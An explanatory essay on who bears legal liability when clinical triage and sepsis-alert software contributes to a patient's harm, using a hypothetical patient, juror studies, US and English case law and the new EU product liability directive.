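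| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The first two rows describe the same treatment and the same harm. In 2020, US adults rated the physician 1.2 points lower when the AI had advised against what she did. Legal scholars had expected physicians to be safest when they gave standard care and ignored a computer's unorthodox advice. These results suggest that ignoring unorthodox advice gives physicians little extra protection, and that following an AI's standard advice is safest.

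By 2023, the gap between the first two rows had shrunk to 0.4 points for US adults. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies recruited participants through different companies, so the samples may also have differed. Among German physicians, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

The ratings are also only a rough guide to how a jury would decide. The researchers told participants that the treatment had caused the harm, which Mr Novak would struggle to prove, and participants did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with one another.

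### Missing what the AI found

In later experiments, participants judged whether the clinician was at fault for missing something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged the brain bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. Its figures for lung cancer were 78.7% and 63.5%.

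Mr Novak's physician is in a safer legal position because the sepsis software also missed his illness. If it had alerted her at nine and she had dismissed the alert, jurors would probably have judged her more harshly, even if the other facts were the same.

That gives physicians a reason to act on every alert. If physicians at Mass General Brigham gave antibiotics to everyone the sepsis model flagged at its best-balanced threshold to avoid lawsuits, they would treat about 220 people a day who didn't have sepsis. Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, also says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety and further tests as a result.

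When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed. Nearly nine in ten of the sepsis alerts would have been false, so a jury might be even more lenient there. But a physician can use the error rate in her defence only if someone has measured it at her hospital or one like it.

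In March 2026 the team published an experiment on the order of work, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty when she read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after. Each group had about 140 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

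The second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Jurors seem to have given her credit for effort or for forming an independent opinion. A hospital might therefore adopt this order of work for legal protection even if it didn't improve diagnoses. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality, which is closer to what happened to Mr Novak.

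### The hospital's staff and the hospital's own choices

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of the nurses it employs. Mr Novak has a reasonable case against his triage nurse. His pulse was in the danger zone of the Emergency Severity Index, and new confusion is a common reason for level 2. She would have to explain why she agreed with level 3, and "the software recommended it" is a weak answer if her job was to check the software.

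Many US emergency physicians work for outside staffing companies, which makes the hospital's liability for them less certain. Courts often still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed the physician was on its staff.

Mr Novak could also claim that the hospital was negligent in how it chose, tested, set up or monitored the software. Suppose it had copied its threshold of 35 from a hospital in another city. This is risky because the same score can mean very different things at different hospitals, as it did with the Epic model. If a few weeks of silent running would have led the hospital to choose 15 instead, Mr Novak's score of 21 would have set off an alert soon after he arrived.

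The hospital could answer that a lower threshold means more false alarms, and that any threshold misses some patients. That is a good defence only if the hospital compared thresholds and had a reason for choosing 35.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, uses a similar invented case in her slides *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. A hospital's software scans 60 facts about each patient every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the risk of sepsis reaches 25%. Before the hospital installed it, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift. If a hospital drops such screening when it installs an alert, a patient has another ground for complaint, because a nurse with a checklist might have caught what the software missed.

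### The American duty to screen

The US Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 adds a duty that doesn't depend on negligence. A hospital that participates in Medicare and has an emergency department must give anyone who comes there for treatment an appropriate medical screening examination to find out whether they have an emergency condition. Triage doesn't meet this duty, because it determines only the order in which patients are seen. If the hospital had sent Mr Novak home based only on a triage level, it would have broken the law even if the software was usually accurate.

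The hospital did examine Mr Novak, although four hours late. The Act sets no fixed time limit, and most federal appeals courts ask only whether a hospital screened the patient as it screens others with similar symptoms. Software that ranks every feverish, confused patient too low may pass that test because it treats them all alike. Mr Novak would probably have to show that staff departed from the hospital's usual procedure, or that the wait was so long and hard to justify that it amounted to a refusal to screen him.

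### A receptionist in Croydon

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) is the leading English case on what a hospital tells waiting patients. Michael Darnley, aged 26, went to an emergency department in south London in May 2010 after someone hit him on the head. He told the receptionist that he felt close to collapse. She said he would have to wait up to four or five hours. In fact, a triage nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes, the standard procedure for head injuries. He left after 19 minutes without telling anyone, collapsed at his mother's house within the hour and had surgery at one in the morning. He has permanent brain damage and severe paralysis on his left side.

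The trial judge and a majority of the Court of Appeal rejected his claim because they thought that receptionists had no legal duty over waiting times and that leaving was his own decision. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that hospitals had long owed a duty of care to people who come to an emergency department, and that this duty included taking reasonable care not to mislead them about when they would get help. The trust owed the duty, so it made no difference that the receptionist had no medical training. Her role did affect the standard she had to meet, which was that of an averagely competent and well-informed emergency receptionist.

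Causation was unusually clear because the judge had found that Darnley would have stayed if he had known he would be seen within 30 minutes, and that prompt surgery would have led to a nearly full recovery. His departure was also foreseeable, so it did not break the link between the bad information and the injury. A commentary in the *Medical Law Review*, *The Impatient Patient and the Unreceptive Receptionist* (2019), praises most of the court's reasoning on duty and breach but calls its treatment of causation "problematic".

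The ruling probably applies to software that gives patients information. Suppose a screen in an English hospital waiting room shows an expected wait of five hours for patients triaged at level 3, but omits that a nurse rechecks anyone with a fever after 30 minutes. If a patient with a fever reads it, goes home and collapses, the trust could hardly escape liability by pointing out that a computer wrote the message.

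The Darnley decision is much less help to a patient who stays to be seen. The trust lost because its receptionist gave Darnley wrong information, not because it gave him too low a priority. The trial judge found no breach in the failure to fast-track him or in leaving him for 19 minutes without seeing a nurse, and the Supreme Court left those findings in place.

### Is the software a product?

In the United States, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't negligent. Courts developed this rule for physical goods and have disagreed about whether it covers software. If it doesn't, a patient harmed by a triage tool has to prove that the vendor was negligent.

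Under either rule, one wrong recommendation doesn't prove that a statistical tool is defective, since everyone expects it to be wrong sometimes. He would have a stronger case if he identified a design flaw that the vendor could reasonably have avoided. If the triage software had no way to record that a patient was confused, for instance, he could argue that a version with that input would have recommended level 2. To test this, he would need the vendor's help or a court order.

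The vendor's natural defence is that a trained clinician stands between its product and the patient. US courts accept a version of this defence for prescription drugs and many medical devices under the *learned intermediary* doctrine. A manufacturer that properly warns the physician doesn't have to warn the patient. The doctrine suits drugs because a physician has to decide to prescribe them.

The doctrine fits Mr Novak's case badly. The nurse saw the recommendation, so the vendor can argue that she was the intermediary. But when the sepsis software raised no alert, no clinician had any advice to assess. The doctrine also mainly concerns warnings, so it is a weaker defence against a claim of bad design.

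Vendors often try to settle liability by contract. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a case about software for preventing heart disease, the licence gave the clinic final responsibility for interpreting scans. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites the ruling as an example of how a contract can help defend a vendor. It also suggests describing AI tools in marketing and training materials as an addition to a clinician's judgement, not a replacement for it.

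Mr Novak never signed the licence, and such a contract doesn't normally take away a patient's right to sue the vendor, but it can change who pays. Suppose a jury awards him $4 million and finds the vendor 50% responsible, the hospital 40% and the physician 10%. If the hospital has agreed to *indemnify* the vendor, or reimburse whatever it has to pay, the hospital's share rises from $1.6 million to $3.6 million. The vendor then pays nothing, even though only it could have fixed the flaw. A large hospital may be able to refuse such a clause, but a small one may have to sign it or do without the software.

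### Few decided cases

The best-known review of decided cases is Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). They analysed more than 800 US injury cases, according to Stanford Medicine, but had to include cases about ordinary software and cases from outside health care because AI so rarely appeared in court decisions. They call the signals from case law "somewhat faint".

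The scarcity of published decisions doesn't show that AI seldom harms patients. Most malpractice claims settle out of court and the rest can take years, so a patient injured in 2025 may not appear in a published decision until the 2030s. Many patients will also never learn that software affected their care. Mr Novak knows that he waited four hours, but not that one program recommended level 3 and another gave him a score of 21.

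Hospitals can't avoid the uncertainty by refusing to use AI. In a policy brief on the same research, Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024) points out that older decision-support software has prevented injuries and malpractice claims, and that failing to adopt new tools could eventually be seen as harmful. If most emergency departments come to use an effective sepsis alert, a patient at a hospital without one may argue that a reasonable hospital would have had it.

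### New European rules from 9 December

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, which settles for its member states a question that divides US courts. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If Mr Novak's hospital were in the EU and had bought its software in 2024, the older, less favourable rules would normally govern his claim.

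Under the directive, he doesn't have to show that the vendor was careless. He has to prove that the software was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Several provisions make this easier:

- If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the vendor fails to do so, the court presumes that the software was defective.
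- The court also presumes a defect if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, he may need to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely.

The vendor may rebut each of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The relevant time includes the period when the vendor still controls the software, for instance through updates.

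The directive also weakens two of the defences that vendors use in the United States. A vendor's liability to the patient is not reduced because someone else, such as the nurse, also made a mistake. No contract can limit or exclude that liability, although the vendor and hospital may still be able to agree on how to divide the cost of compensation.

The hard part will be deciding what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and if the product is meant to prevent harm, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. A sepsis alert that does not go off when a patient goes into shock has plainly failed. But if the vendor disclosed that the tool catches 60% of cases, the vendor will argue that nobody was entitled to expect more. If a court accepts that, Mr Novak would have to show that the software performed worse than disclosed, or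 that 60% was not good enough.

The vendor could also blame the threshold, which the hospital chose. A hospital that only uses software isn't liable under the directive, though one that substantially modifies it outside the vendor's control can count as its manufacturer. Mr Novak's claim over the threshold would therefore fall under national negligence law, where the directive's rules that make claims easier to prove wouldn't apply. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring them back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

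Each country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December, and many may miss the date. By September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve more had drafts, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith. France had published no text, and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules cover apps, software and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

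National laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this. Compensation for pain and suffering will still depend on national law, and for a man who has lost both feet it could be a large part of the award.

### Should one clinician answer for it all?

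Physicians expect to take the blame when a patient is harmed. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* predicted that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault", because the doctor is supposed to oversee the machine.

There is a good argument that holding the physician liable is unfair. The vendor decided what the triage software would predict and which facts it would use. The hospital bought it, set the sepsis threshold and decided how many physicians would work that evening. They made these decisions before Mr Novak's physician had heard of him, but her name is the one beside the diagnosis in his chart. Software licences that give clinicians "final responsibility" shift more of the blame to her, though she had no say in them. Holding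 her liable is also a poor way to prevent the next injury. A hospital can protect every later patient by correcting a threshold once, whereas a judgement against one physician mostly leads her colleagues to order more tests.

The reply is that somebody has to be responsible for the whole patient. If each party answers only for its own part, the vendor can say its software performed as described, the hospital that its threshold was within the usual range, and the nurse that she followed the recommendation, even though Mr Novak has lost his feet. A physician who knows she will have to answer for the outcome has a reason to open the chart of a level 3 patient when something looks wrong, and she has the authority to overrule the software.

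This argument is persuasive once a physician has taken charge of a patient. It is much less persuasive for Mr Novak's four hours in the waiting room, because the threat of a lawsuit can make a physician more careful only about things she can notice and change. The law could hold her liable for her own decisions and also hold the hospital liable to the patient for everything that happened there. The hospital could then recover part of the money from the vendor, and patients would not need to find out which program or person made the mistake. Darnley, for example, sued the trust and won, although nobody ever established which of the two receptionists on duty had spoken to him.
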